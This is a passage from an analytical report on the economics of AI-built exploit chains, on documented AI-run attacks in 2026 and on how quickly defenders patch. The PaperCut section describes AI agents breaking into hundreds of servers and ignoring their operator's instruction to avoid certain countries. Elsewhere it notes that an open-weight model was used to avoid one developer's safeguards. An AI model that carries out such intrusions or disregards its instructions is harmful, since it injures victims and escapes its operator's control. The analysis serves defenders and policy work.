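The NCSC also thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. Detection helps more the faster someone responds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest just over five, so a company that reviews its security alerts once a day might not find the intrusion until the data has been stolen.

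## How much AI lowers the cost of a multi-bug attack

Published figures suggest that AI agents could cut the cost of building four exploits from about $132,000 to about $8,000, about one sixteenth as much. This estimate is generous because it covers only turning known flaws into exploits. If the attacker also has to find new flaws and make the exploits reliable, the exploit chain becomes perhaps two to six times cheaper to build. The chain may also stop working sooner, which could cancel most of the remaining saving.

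### A worked example

Nobody has published the full costs of a chain, with or without AI, so this example is only an illustration. It uses the median of 22 days per exploit from the BUSBY records, so four exploits take 88 days. At an assumed $1,500 a day for an expert, they cost $132,000. For the agents, it uses the average of about $2,000 in AI charges that Xiao and colleagues reported for a Windows exploit, so four cost about $8,000.

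The daily rate comes to about $390,000 a year. Ablon and Bogart assumed about $210,000 a year for a typical developer, but they also described small companies whose best researchers earned mid-to-high six-figure salaries.

The saving is smaller if AI also helps other people find the chain's flaws. If such collisions double the rate at which flaws are lost, a four-flaw chain lasts an average of 0.86 years before losing its first flaw, instead of 1.7.

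| | Experts, before AI | AI agents, with flaws lost twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of four exploits | $132,000 | $8,000 |
| Average time to first loss | 1.7 years | 0.86 years |
| Cost per year of use | $77,000 | $9,300 |

AI makes building the chain about 16 times cheaper and a year of use about eight times cheaper. Collisions would have to become about 16 times as frequent to cancel the whole saving. Replacing only the lost flaw, rather than the whole chain, would lower the yearly costs with and without AI by the same proportion.

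The eightfold figure compares an attacker today with one before AI. An attacker who still relies on experts now also loses flaws faster, and pays about $153,000 per year of use. An attacker choosing agents over experts today still saves sixteenfold on this part of the work.

### How long experts really take

The 88 days are calendar days. Ablon and Bogart converted the 22 days for each exploit into about 16 working days. Four exploits then take about 63 working days, which cost $94,000 at $1,500 a day, or $51,000 at Ablon and Bogart's own rate of about $805 a day. Using working days and the lower rate reduces the saving from AI from sixteenfold to sixfold.

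A second problem is that the expert's cost is based on the median development time, which makes it too low. The total for four exploits depends on the average, which a few very slow exploits raise. One in ten took more than 90 days, so a chain of four has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one that slow. Ablon and Bogart's chart of development times implies an average of about 50 calendar days. At that rate, four exploits take 143 working days and cost between $115,000 and $215,000, or 14 to 27 times the cost with AI. This probably overstates the labour, because developers sometimes put a difficult exploit aside for months.

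The $132,000 is therefore a reasonable middle figure for the software in the BUSBY records, which end in 2016. Phones have become harder to attack since then. Ellis cites a 2019 talk in which security researcher Mark Dowd said that an attack to remove an iPhone's restrictions had about five components in 2015 and about ten by 2019. A longer chain costs both experts and agents more, so its length changes the ratio of their costs only if the added exploits are harder for one than for the other.

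### Known flaws stop working sooner

The agents in the Windows test built their $8,000 chain from N-days, flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, while BUSBY's developers built their $132,000 chain from zero-days, which were still secret. The two chains do not last equally long.

A chain of N-days works only until the target installs the fixes. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically offers a patch to 90% of devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. If the AI-built chain works for 11 days against such a target, it costs about $730 a day, compared with about $210 a day for the experts' zero-day chain over its average life of 1.7 years. The AI-built chain becomes cheaper per day only if the target takes more than about 38 days to patch.

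The sixteenfold saving applies best to an attacker who wants to break into slow-patching organisations once, soon after a fix appears. This attacker doesn't need to search for flaws or keep them secret, with or without AI. An attacker who needs lasting access to a well-maintained phone has to pay for both the search and the secrecy.

### Cheap failures and hard steps

AI also makes failure cheaper. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, a blog post on security economics from August 2026, argues that this matters more than the cost of a successful attempt. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

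P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three thousand give 95%. At $20 per attempt, as in Anthropic's OpenBSD search, a thousand attempts cost $20,000 and three thousand cost $60,000, whereas a human team would be unlikely to try anything even a thousand times.

Vauda also points out that retries do not help if one step in a chain is impossible, citing the open-weight model Kimi K3. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that K3 could not run its own code in V8 through any of 41 known flaws, while leading American models managed it for 20. Vauda calls this a wall, but a model that could exploit 7% of such flaws would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20. An attacker can also switch to a better model.

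While building an exploit chain, an attacker can test each exploit privately and retry after failures, so the expected costs of the steps add up. One difficult step can therefore account for most of the cost of building the chain. When the attacker uses the chain on a real target, the success rates of the steps multiply.

The $2,000 average doesn't reflect this problem because it covers only the flaws that the agents exploited, and they failed on 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. An attacker may have only one known flaw in a particular layer, and it may be one of the hard ones. In the test on Chrome's V8 engine, extra runs produced exploits for three more flaws at about $12,000 each. With one exploit at that price and three at $2,000, the chain costs $18,000 and the saving is about sevenfold.

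### What happens if experts still do the rest

Finding the flaws is the largest cost missing from both sides of the example. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that it generally takes longer than building the exploit. At about 30 days per flaw, finding all four adds $180,000 to the experts' bill, for a total of $312,000.

The cost of the same search with AI is uncertain. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost about $20,000, and VentureBeat puts the cost of Anthropic's search of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, at about $10,000. A search might find several flaws that are useful in a chain, or none. The table is based on the assumption that each search finds one useful flaw.

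The two studies also differ on reliability. Ablon and Bogart's 22 days cover the work up to a fully functioning exploit, and they say buyers wanted exploits that work on several versions and configurations. Xiao and colleagues checked each exploit on a fresh copy of the exact Windows version the agent had attacked. If an expert needs another seven days per exploit to make it dependable on other versions and configurations, that adds $42,000 to the cost with AI. Ten days of expert supervision for the whole chain would add $15,000.

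| What the estimate includes | Experts only | With AI | Times cheaper to build | Times cheaper per year of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development only | $132,000 | $8,000 | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| Development, plus expert reliability work on AI exploits | $132,000 | $50,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Search and development, AI search at $10,000 per flaw | $312,000 | $48,000 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Search and development, AI search at $20,000 per flaw | $312,000 | $88,000 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
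| Search and development, experts still search | $312,000 | $188,000 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| AI search at $20,000 per flaw, plus expert reliability work and supervision | $312,000 | $145,000 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The last column again assumes that the chain loses flaws twice as fast. If experts still do the searching, AI makes the chain cheaper to build but about 20% more expensive per year of use. Expert searching and doubled losses are unlikely to coincide for long, because collisions would double mainly as a result of AI making searching cheap for many people, and the attacker could use the same tools. An attacker who needs experts to find flaws that AI misses would probably also face fewer collisions.

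In the last row, the chain costs less than half as much to build, but a year of use costs almost the same. The seven days of reliability work per exploit are a guess, but they affect the result more than any plausible error in the $2,000. If agents could do that work for a few hundred dollars, the saving would again be about threefold, even with supervision.

XBOW's Chrome chain, a real project, provides a partial check on the example. Its AI charges were about $40,000, five times the example's $8,000. Each person who worked on it full time for the six days would add $9,000 at the assumed daily rate, not counting earlier work. This suggests that adding up average costs for separate exploits underestimates the cost of a complete chain.

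The estimate also leaves out a possible saving from building fewer spare exploits. One development group told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its finished exploits went unused. Developers often built exploits before they had a customer, and risked losing them if the bug was patched or someone else found it. If agents can build an exploit within hours of a request, an attacker needs fewer spares. For a group that used only half of what it built, this could double the saving per exploit used.

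### Upkeep and operations

If total upkeep equals the experts' $312,000 search and development cost after 15 months, the middle of Ellis's range for the best-defended targets, then upkeep costs about $250,000 a year. Before AI, building and upkeep together cost about $430,000 per year of use. If agents do the search and development for $88,000 but the attacker loses flaws twice as fast, the total falls to about $350,000, a saving of only 18%.

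If agents also made upkeep 16 times cheaper, the yearly total would fall to about $117,000, a nearly fourfold saving. One reason to expect progress is that repairing an exploit after an update means comparing two versions of a program to work out what changed, which is how the agents started in the patch tests. But the agents in those tests did not have to keep an exploit working through a year of updates, so upkeep remains one of the largest unknowns in the estimate.

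The cost of operations reduces the saving further. Tierney and colleagues assume that the implant that keeps access open takes at least four times the resources of one exploit. At four times, the implant costs $132,000 at the example's rates. Including it doubles the cost with experts to $264,000 and raises the cost with AI to $140,000, so AI saves less than half. An attacker who already has an implant, or can use it in many operations, avoids most of this expense.

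Ellis writes that attackers need more than an exploit to benefit from a flaw, such as research on the target, computers to run the attack from, and staff who can avoid exposure. State agencies may spend tens of millions of dollars maintaining these capabilities. If an operation costs $1 million in total and AI cuts $124,000 from the cost of exploit development, the total falls by about 12%.

### Why broker prices and AI charges do not compare

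Many articles divide the price of a phone exploit chain by the cost of running a model. Live in the Future's *An AI Found a 27-Year-Old Bug That Every Human Missed* compares the $20 cost of one run in Anthropic's OpenBSD search with a $5 million exploit and reports a "250,000x cost compression". The article's table uses $300 to $1,000 per important flaw, which allows for the other runs, and still shows a 3,000- to 23,000-fold reduction.

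The headline ratio of 250,000 is based on two different products. The most serious OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, while $5 million is what a broker might offer for a complete and exclusive chain that takes over a phone. The ratio also includes the cost of only one of roughly 1,000 runs. Using the $20,000 cost of the whole search lowers it to 250.

The remaining factor of 250 is still a price divided by a production cost. The top price also reflects scarcity, secrecy and the risk of the trade, and human developers had always been paid far less than that. Even without AI, dividing $5 million by Ablon and Bogart's minimum labour cost of $29,915 would suggest that human developers had already made exploits 167 times cheaper by 2017. Brokers' commissions explain only a little of the gap between the top price and developers' pay, since two former brokers cited by Ellis put them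 at about 15% to 17%.

A closer comparison is between one AI search and one expert search. At $1,500 a day, an expert's month of searching costs $45,000, a little over twice as much as the $20,000 AI search of OpenBSD. If the AI search produced 40 equally useful flaws at $500 each, it was 90 times cheaper per flaw than an expert who finds one in a month. The true saving is probably between twofold and 90-fold, because Ablon and Bogart's sources were looking for flaws they could exploit, while many of the AI's findings may be of no use to an attacker.

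Broker prices are sometimes closer to costs. Ablon and Bogart found that most exploits for government buyers sold for $50,000 to $100,000, while a researcher who finished four a year cost $52,500 per exploit. Errata Security's *Some notes on the RAND 0day report* (2017), a practitioner's response to their study, agreed that a full iPhone chain cost about $1 million and most other exploits closer to $100,000. The price of an ordinary exploit was therefore at most about twice its production cost. Price is the least reliable guide to cost for the multi-million-dollar phone chains that articles usually use as examples.

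A chain's price can still help an agency decide whether to buy or build one. But the agency would have to compare that price with the full cost of building an equally reliable chain, including staff and upkeep, and allow for the chance that its own attempt fails.

### When smaller targets become worth attacking

A fall in cost can matter even if nobody uses it to attack a phone. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple model, which Vauda summarises:

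value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

If an attacker makes a $5 profit from each victim, an exploit that costs $33,000 to develop needs 6,600 victims to break even, and one that costs $2,000 needs 400. At the lower cost, programs with only a few thousand users become worth attacking. AI could find many easy flaws in such programs, whereas a human attacker would have looked for one difficult flaw in a program with millions of users.

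This part of the argument depends on the other costs staying small, but not on comparing AI charges with broker prices. If running the operation costs a fixed $20,000, the minimum number of victims falls only from 10,600 to 4,400. The attacker needs agents to cut those other costs too, or has to spread them over many programs.

Vauda expected costs to fall first for these smaller targets, but concluded that the opportunity had grown more at the top of the market, based on the gap between the $20,000 search and Crowdfense's $7 million offer. This repeats the mistake of comparing the cost of a search with the price of a finished chain. Vauda also describes a thousandfold fall in costs, but the published figures for exploit development support a fall of about sixteenfold.

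### Which part of the work was the bottleneck

Xiao and colleagues argue that exploit development was the step that depended most on scarce expertise. They think the main limit on attacks using newly patched flaws is now "just a few thousand dollars and API access" (paid use of a model over the internet). They accept that the rest of a campaign still takes time and money.

There is good evidence that the expertise was scarce. In Ablon and Bogart's chart of 21 BUSBY researchers, three people produced 92 of the 204 exploits. Ablon and Bogart also report that the most skilled researchers were at least ten times rarer than people who could find simple flaws. Such a shortage can limit the number of attacks even when salaries are a small part of an operation's budget.

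The opposing view is that most attackers lacked something other than exploits. Live in the Future, despite its headline, concedes that an exploit still needs an attack operation around it, which organised groups have and less skilled criminals mostly do not. The unsold exploits also suggest that something other than supply limited some buyers' operations, though those exploits may not have suited the buyers' targets.

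Many intruders did not need an exploit. Ellis cites Mandiant, a security company, whose figures for 2024 show that exploits were the first way in for 33% of intrusions and stolen login details for 16%. Ellis gives $5,000 as a typical price for taking over a cloud account. A four-exploit chain at $132,000 costs about 26 times as much as such a takeover, while one at $8,000 costs less than twice as much. Cheap chains could therefore attract attackers who used to buy stolen access, if they can afford to run them.

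According to the Atlantic Council, American government agencies put extreme weight on accuracy, trust and stealth, which pushes them towards expensive exploits. It also says that well-connected middlemen raise prices further. An agency that rejects an exploit because it might be detected gains little from a cheaper one of uncertain quality.

Ellis argued in April 2026 that AI was making flaws much cheaper to find, but that turning them into working attacks was becoming far more expensive because modern chains need more parts. The Windows results, published in June, weaken the second claim for individual exploits. They do not refute it for complete chains, since each result involved bypassing only one layer and the costs of maintaining several parts still accumulate.

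The two sides are partly describing different attackers. Cheap exploits most benefit a criminal group that has malware, computers and a way to collect ransoms, but nobody who can analyse a patch. An intelligence agency with its own exploit developers gains less, because it spends much of its money on staying hidden and keeping access. Xiao and colleagues' claim was also ahead of what public models could do in June, when Anthropic's best one could not complete any of the eight Windows exploits. If exploit development was the bottleneck for criminals, attacks on newly patched flaws should increase as models with this ability become widely available.

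## AI-assisted exploitation seen in real attacks

AI agents have made some real attacks faster and larger, mostly against flaws that software makers had already fixed. Attackers exploited more newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Google has identified a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals made with AI. None of the best-documented AI cases involved the kind of new chain of secret flaws that brokers buy for millions of dollars.

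### Zero-days used in attacks before 2026

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days it knows attackers have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, compared with 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023. Totals for past years keep changing as investigators uncover old attacks. The 2023 total was originally 97 (Stone and Sadowski, 2024, *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*), and the 2024 total was reported as 75 (Paganini, 2025, *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws*). The 2025 figure will probably rise a little too.

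The count is of individual flaws rather than attacks, so a chain of three zero-days adds three to the total. Phone zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute this partly to chains with three or more flaws, and partly to researchers recovering complete chains where they had previously found only fragments. Both factors can raise the total without any increase in attacks.

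Google attributed the first use of 42 of the 90 zero-days of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. It firmly attributed 15 to commercial spyware vendors, 12 to states and nine to criminals seeking money. Three more were probably the work of Chinese state groups, and one fell somewhere between crime and espionage. (These add up to 40, and the article does not explain the other two.) It was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. Criminals used five in 2024 and ten in 2023, so they were already using zero-days before AI models could reliably build exploits. Because more than half of the 90 have no known user, a change in these shares may only reflect which attackers were identified.

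### The rise in exploitation in 2026

The figures in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) run to August 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws, including both zero-days and N-days, in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
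|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 |

The monthly averages in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) imply that exploitation of N-days nearly tripled, while zero-days rose by about 38%. Google's researchers described the increase as driven by rapid attacks with high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". That is partly fair, but zero-days still account for about 40% of the increase. At eleven a month, they total about 88 in eight months, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

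August had 22 zero-days. Without it, the monthly average for the year would be between nine and ten. One month is too little to establish a trend, particularly when a single exploit chain can add several flaws to the count.

The researchers thought it "possible" that attackers were using AI to analyse patches and published proofs of concept. The figures are consistent with this, but growth in disclosures could also explain them. Monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If that share stays the same while disclosures double, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, even if no attacker uses AI.

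AI may have increased attacks partly through defenders' use of it. An AI research agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. The flaw was disclosed in February, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more groups within seven. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a July estimate from the security company VulnCheck that attackers had used about 1% of AI-discovered flaws. That is around four times the rate for all flaws disclosed in 2026, though the two figures come from different datasets. A higher rate is unsurprising, because half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's data let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others.

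### A zero-day exploit that Google believes AI made

On 11 May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many organisations at once. The exploit bypassed the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. The criminals' mistakes probably also hindered their plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

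The exploit required a valid username and password. The attack therefore had two steps, stealing a login and then using the exploit, and bore little resemblance to a phone or browser exploit chain. The flaw was a logic error in which a programmer had written in an exception that the software should never have trusted. Google argues that language models are good at spotting where code does something other than what it was meant to do, while automated testing tools mostly look for crashes.

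Google had "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published evidence comes mainly from the code, which contained long teaching-style comments, tidy textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The difference matters for costs because exploiting a simple logic error may take little work once someone has noticed it.

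### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented AI-run campaign began on 31 August 2026 against PaperCut, print-management software that many schools and companies run on their own servers. GreyNoise, which studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, traced the campaign to someone who probably speaks Russian. PaperCut's developer had published an advisory about the flaws four days before the campaign began, and the attacker started with both the patched and unpatched versions.

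The attacker took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to controlling a first victim's print server. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries, belonging to 395 identified organisations and others that GreyNoise could not name.

| Furthest stage measured | Servers | Share |
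|---|---|---|
| Attacker controlled the print server | 440 | 100% |
| Attacker collected login details | 280 | 64% |
| Attacker collected system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Attacker gained full control of the organisation's Windows network | 12 | 3% |

The attacker did not follow up on every break-in, so the 3% is not a success rate. When the agents took over a whole network, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra, a much stronger model than most attackers can use without safeguards, took a median of 15.4 hours to cross the hardened test network Zero Energy. Some real networks were much easier. In a few cases the print server already had full administrator rights, and in others the owner had never fixed flaws from 2021.

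Four hours is far less than the 22 days that human developers in RAND's study typically needed for an exploit. But PaperCut is a much easier target than a phone. It runs by default with the highest privileges on a Windows server, so taking over the program gives control of the machine without a second exploit. The attacker also searched for other people's published exploits first, which may have saved time.

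GreyNoise did not report what the campaign cost. If the exploit cost $2,000 to develop, like a Windows exploit in Anthropic's tests, that was less than $5 for each of the 440 compromised servers. At the $33,000 per exploit assumed for human experts, it would have been $75 per server. Without agents, handling the servers at one hour each would have taken one person 11 working weeks and cost about $44,000 at $100 an hour, more than either estimate for the exploit. In a mass campaign, AI may therefore save more on operations than on building the exploit.

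The agents were also hard to control. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on that list. Criminals who avoid certain countries often do so to stay out of trouble with the police there, and an agent that ignores the instruction can get its owner into that trouble. At least one attack failed because a commercial web filter blocked it.

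### Automated attacks on patched flaws

In November, Google reported a more general version of the same approach. Its researchers found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which analyzed software updates, identified the flaws they fixed and built attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that the system could then try those attacks without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

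*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) attributes the system to Russian-speaking hackers. Whether the attack was the first depends on what counts as fully automated. The PaperCut attacker's agents had stopped at least once to ask permission to continue. But a campaign that the security company Palo Alto Networks described in July needed only one instruction from its operator, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. Its AI agent used exploits other people had published, and switched to a more promising product when its first choice offered few exploitable targets.

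Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had broken into, so the case shows that criminals have automated this work but not how well the system performs. Google also sells security products, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's AI defences alongside the warning. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, was more measured, saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

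Otto reports that these tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces for investigators, so they suit criminals better than intelligence agencies.

### How investigators recognise AI

An exploit works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and a victim's records usually show only what the exploit did. Speed is a clue that a model was involved, but ordinary scripts can also attack hundreds of servers a minute.

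Investigators learn far more when they obtain the attacker's own files. For the PaperCut campaign, Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes recovered files whose timestamps show the project's progress from research to working attack tools. Blackpoint's account supports GreyNoise's, and together they are much stronger evidence than the style of a script. Google also discovered exploit_agent through a server that its operator had left exposed.

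AI developers can also see what attackers ask their models to do. Google's May report describes a North Korean group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. But a developer cannot see the prompts when someone runs its open-weight model on their own computers. The PaperCut agents used OpenAI's coding tool with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the safeguards in OpenAI's models did not apply.

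An attacker who deletes a model's comments and secures the server may leave no sign that AI was involved, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the known cases. Public databases don't help much because they have no standard label for flaws that AI found, and cloud companies often fix such flaws without publishing an entry.

Spyware vendors and state agencies are the most likely users of phone exploit chains built with AI, and the best at hiding. Browser flaws made up less than 10% of the zero-days Google counted in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute this low share to stronger browser defences, but they also think attackers have become harder to observe. If an agency used AI to build a browser exploit chain this year, Google might count the flaws it used as ordinary zero-days, or not find them for several years.

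### Why the known cases are not new chains

Attackers also have good reasons to use AI on easier work, so poor visibility probably isn't the whole explanation. The PaperCut attacker, for example, did not have to search for new flaws or escape a sandbox. The models that did best at exploiting browsers in tests were available only to selected partners or came with safeguards. An attacker limited to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which failed the V8 tests in July, would have had little chance of building a browser chain.

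Even skilled attackers avoid looking for more new flaws than they need. In late 2025 Google obtained an exploit chain against SonicWall's remote-access devices that combined three flaws. SonicWall had already fixed two of them, in March 2024 and January 2025, and only the last step used a zero-day. Charrier and colleagues do not link this chain to AI. But an agent that builds exploits from patches could supply the first two parts of such a chain with little effort, so the attacker would have to find one new flaw instead of three.

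Some attackers can get what they want without fully compromising a device. Charrier and colleagues describe an exploit for Samsung phones that used a single flaw in image-handling software to reach all the photos and videos on the phone. A spy who wanted only those files would have no reason to pay for the rest of an exploit chain.

Stolen source code could also make new flaws easier to find. In 2025, Chinese-linked spies broke into technology companies, and Google suspects they may have taken source code and development documents to look for zero-days. AI agents have achieved some of their best test results when they could read source code, so stolen code is more useful to an attacker who has agents. The motive is unconfirmed, and there is no public example of a resulting exploit.

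### Shared chains and attacks that need none

The cost per attacker can also fall when several attackers use the same chain. Several separate groups used DarkSword, a chain of six flaws for taking over iPhones. At $33,000 per exploit, six exploits would cost $198,000, and three groups splitting that equally would pay $66,000 each, a saving of two thirds without any help from AI. The real cost of DarkSword is unknown, and for a current iPhone it was probably much higher.

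Spyware vendors spread the cost of an exploit chain across their customers. A vendor that pays $7 million for an iPhone chain and serves 20 customers needs $350,000 from each to cover the purchase. Chinese espionage groups also appear to share exploits more than they used to. Charrier and colleagues infer this from the growing number of separate groups that use the same flaw soon after its disclosure.

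Sharing also raises the risk of discovery. At RAND's rate of discovery, a six-flaw chain would last about 14 months on average before losing its first flaw, and heavy use could shorten that. Losing a flaw would matter less if AI agents supplied cheap replacements, so sharing and AI could lower costs together.

Many of the most profitable attacks don't depend on an exploit chain. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

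The cost of exploits would hardly have mattered to these thieves, since even the $20 million that some brokers offer for a phone exploit chain is only about 0.3% of what they took.

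## How quickly defenders patch, and how quickly they would need to

Most known AI-assisted attacks worked because the victims had not installed an available fix. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch serious flaws, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report, while agents in Anthropic's tests turned Windows fixes into working exploits in less than a day. Patching was too slow even before agents could do this, because by 2024 attacks on exploited flaws began, on average, before the fix came out. AI has since added to the backlog of unfixed flaws by finding them faster than many software makers can fix them.

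### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant, Google's security company, measures *time to exploit* from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It then turned negative, meaning that on average the first known attack came before the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

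| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

An attack that starts 30 days before the fix counts as −30, and one that starts 30 days after counts as 30, so zero-days pull the average down. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives this large share as one reason the average fell that year, and faster attacks on N-days as another.

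The average mixes the two kinds of flaw, so it is a poor guide to how long defenders have once a fix is out. Suppose the 2023 average of 5 days covers all 138 flaws. If attacks on the zero-days began one day before the fix on average, attacks on the 41 N-days must have begun an average of 19 days after it. If the zero-day attacks began 10 days before the fix, the N-day average would be about 40 days after it.

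Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* takes the −7 to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That applies only to flaws attackers are known to have used, which were 0.23% of those disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. The latest averages are also provisional. The 2025 average will rise if attackers first use a 2025 flaw in 2027, and fall if more zero-day attacks on 2025 flaws are discovered.

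AI explains little of the trend. Most of the drop in the average, 58 of 70 days, happened by 2023, long before AI models could reliably build exploits. Mandiant itself judged that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI.

Fast patching still helps when the first attack comes before the fix. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and three more used it after Microsoft released patches in late July. Prompt patching could have kept out the later three, but it would not have removed intruders who were already inside. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. After a zero-day attack, the owner of an exposed server has to look for intruders as well as install the fix.

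### How long organisations take to patch

Verizon's report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, and this method overtook stolen login details for the first time in the report's 19-year history, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

Patching slowed in the same period. The median time to patch rose from 32 days, according to *Vulnerability Watch* by Tenable, a security company that supplied some of the data. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the new figure as 43 days but calls it a mean. The typical organisation also had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before.

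Together, these changes probably doubled the number of serious flaws that a typical organisation has open at any moment. That number is roughly the rate at which flaws arrive multiplied by how long each one stays open, so it grew by a factor of about 1.5 × (43 ÷ 32) = 2.0. The result is approximate because the calculation requires the mean time open, and Tenable's figure is a median.

According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to organisations falling behind on patches than to AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. Mandiant saw no similar rise in its cases. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of its 2025 investigations with a known entry point, compared with 33% in 2024, and exploits had been the most common entry point for six years. Slower patching is therefore better established than a general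 increase in break-ins through software flaws.

### The exposure window

A device is exposed from the moment an exploit exists until its owner installs the fix:

exposure = time until the fix is installed − time until an exploit exists

If defenders install the fix before an exploit arrives, exposure is zero. Xiao and colleagues give two examples of how long exploits used to take. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix in 2017, and the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in remote-access equipment, took about two weeks to appear in 2023. Of 25 N-days that Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

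In the 2026 Windows test, Claude Mythos Preview finished all eight exploits within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*, though Axios gave 5.7 hours for the slowest. The table compares three exploit times with Verizon's 43 days and with the day 7 (90% of devices) and day 11 (forced restart) milestones of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service.

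| Day the device gets the fix | Exploit after 59 days | Exploit after 14 days | Exploit after 18 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | No exposure | No exposure | 6 days |
| Day 11 | No exposure | No exposure | 10 days |
| Day 43 | No exposure | 29 days | 42 days |

AI has made fast patching more valuable. When an exploit took 59 days, an organisation gained nothing by patching on day 7 instead of day 43. When an exploit takes 18 hours, the earlier patch avoids 36 days of exposure. Still faster exploits would make little difference, since cutting 18 hours to one would add less than a day to any figure in the last column. Nearly all of the remaining exposure now depends on how quickly the defender patches.

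An attack is possible on each of these days, but most devices will not be attacked. The Windows exploits also required an account on the machine, and an attacker still has to find targets. But real attackers can do this quickly too. The PaperCut campaign began four days after the advisory.

A large organisation that has patched 90% of its machines is still easy to enter. If an attacker can reach 20 machines chosen at random, and each has a 10% chance of lacking the patch, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With 99% coverage it is still 18%. The slowest machines to be patched therefore matter more than the typical one, and average and median patch times don't show how long the slowest take.

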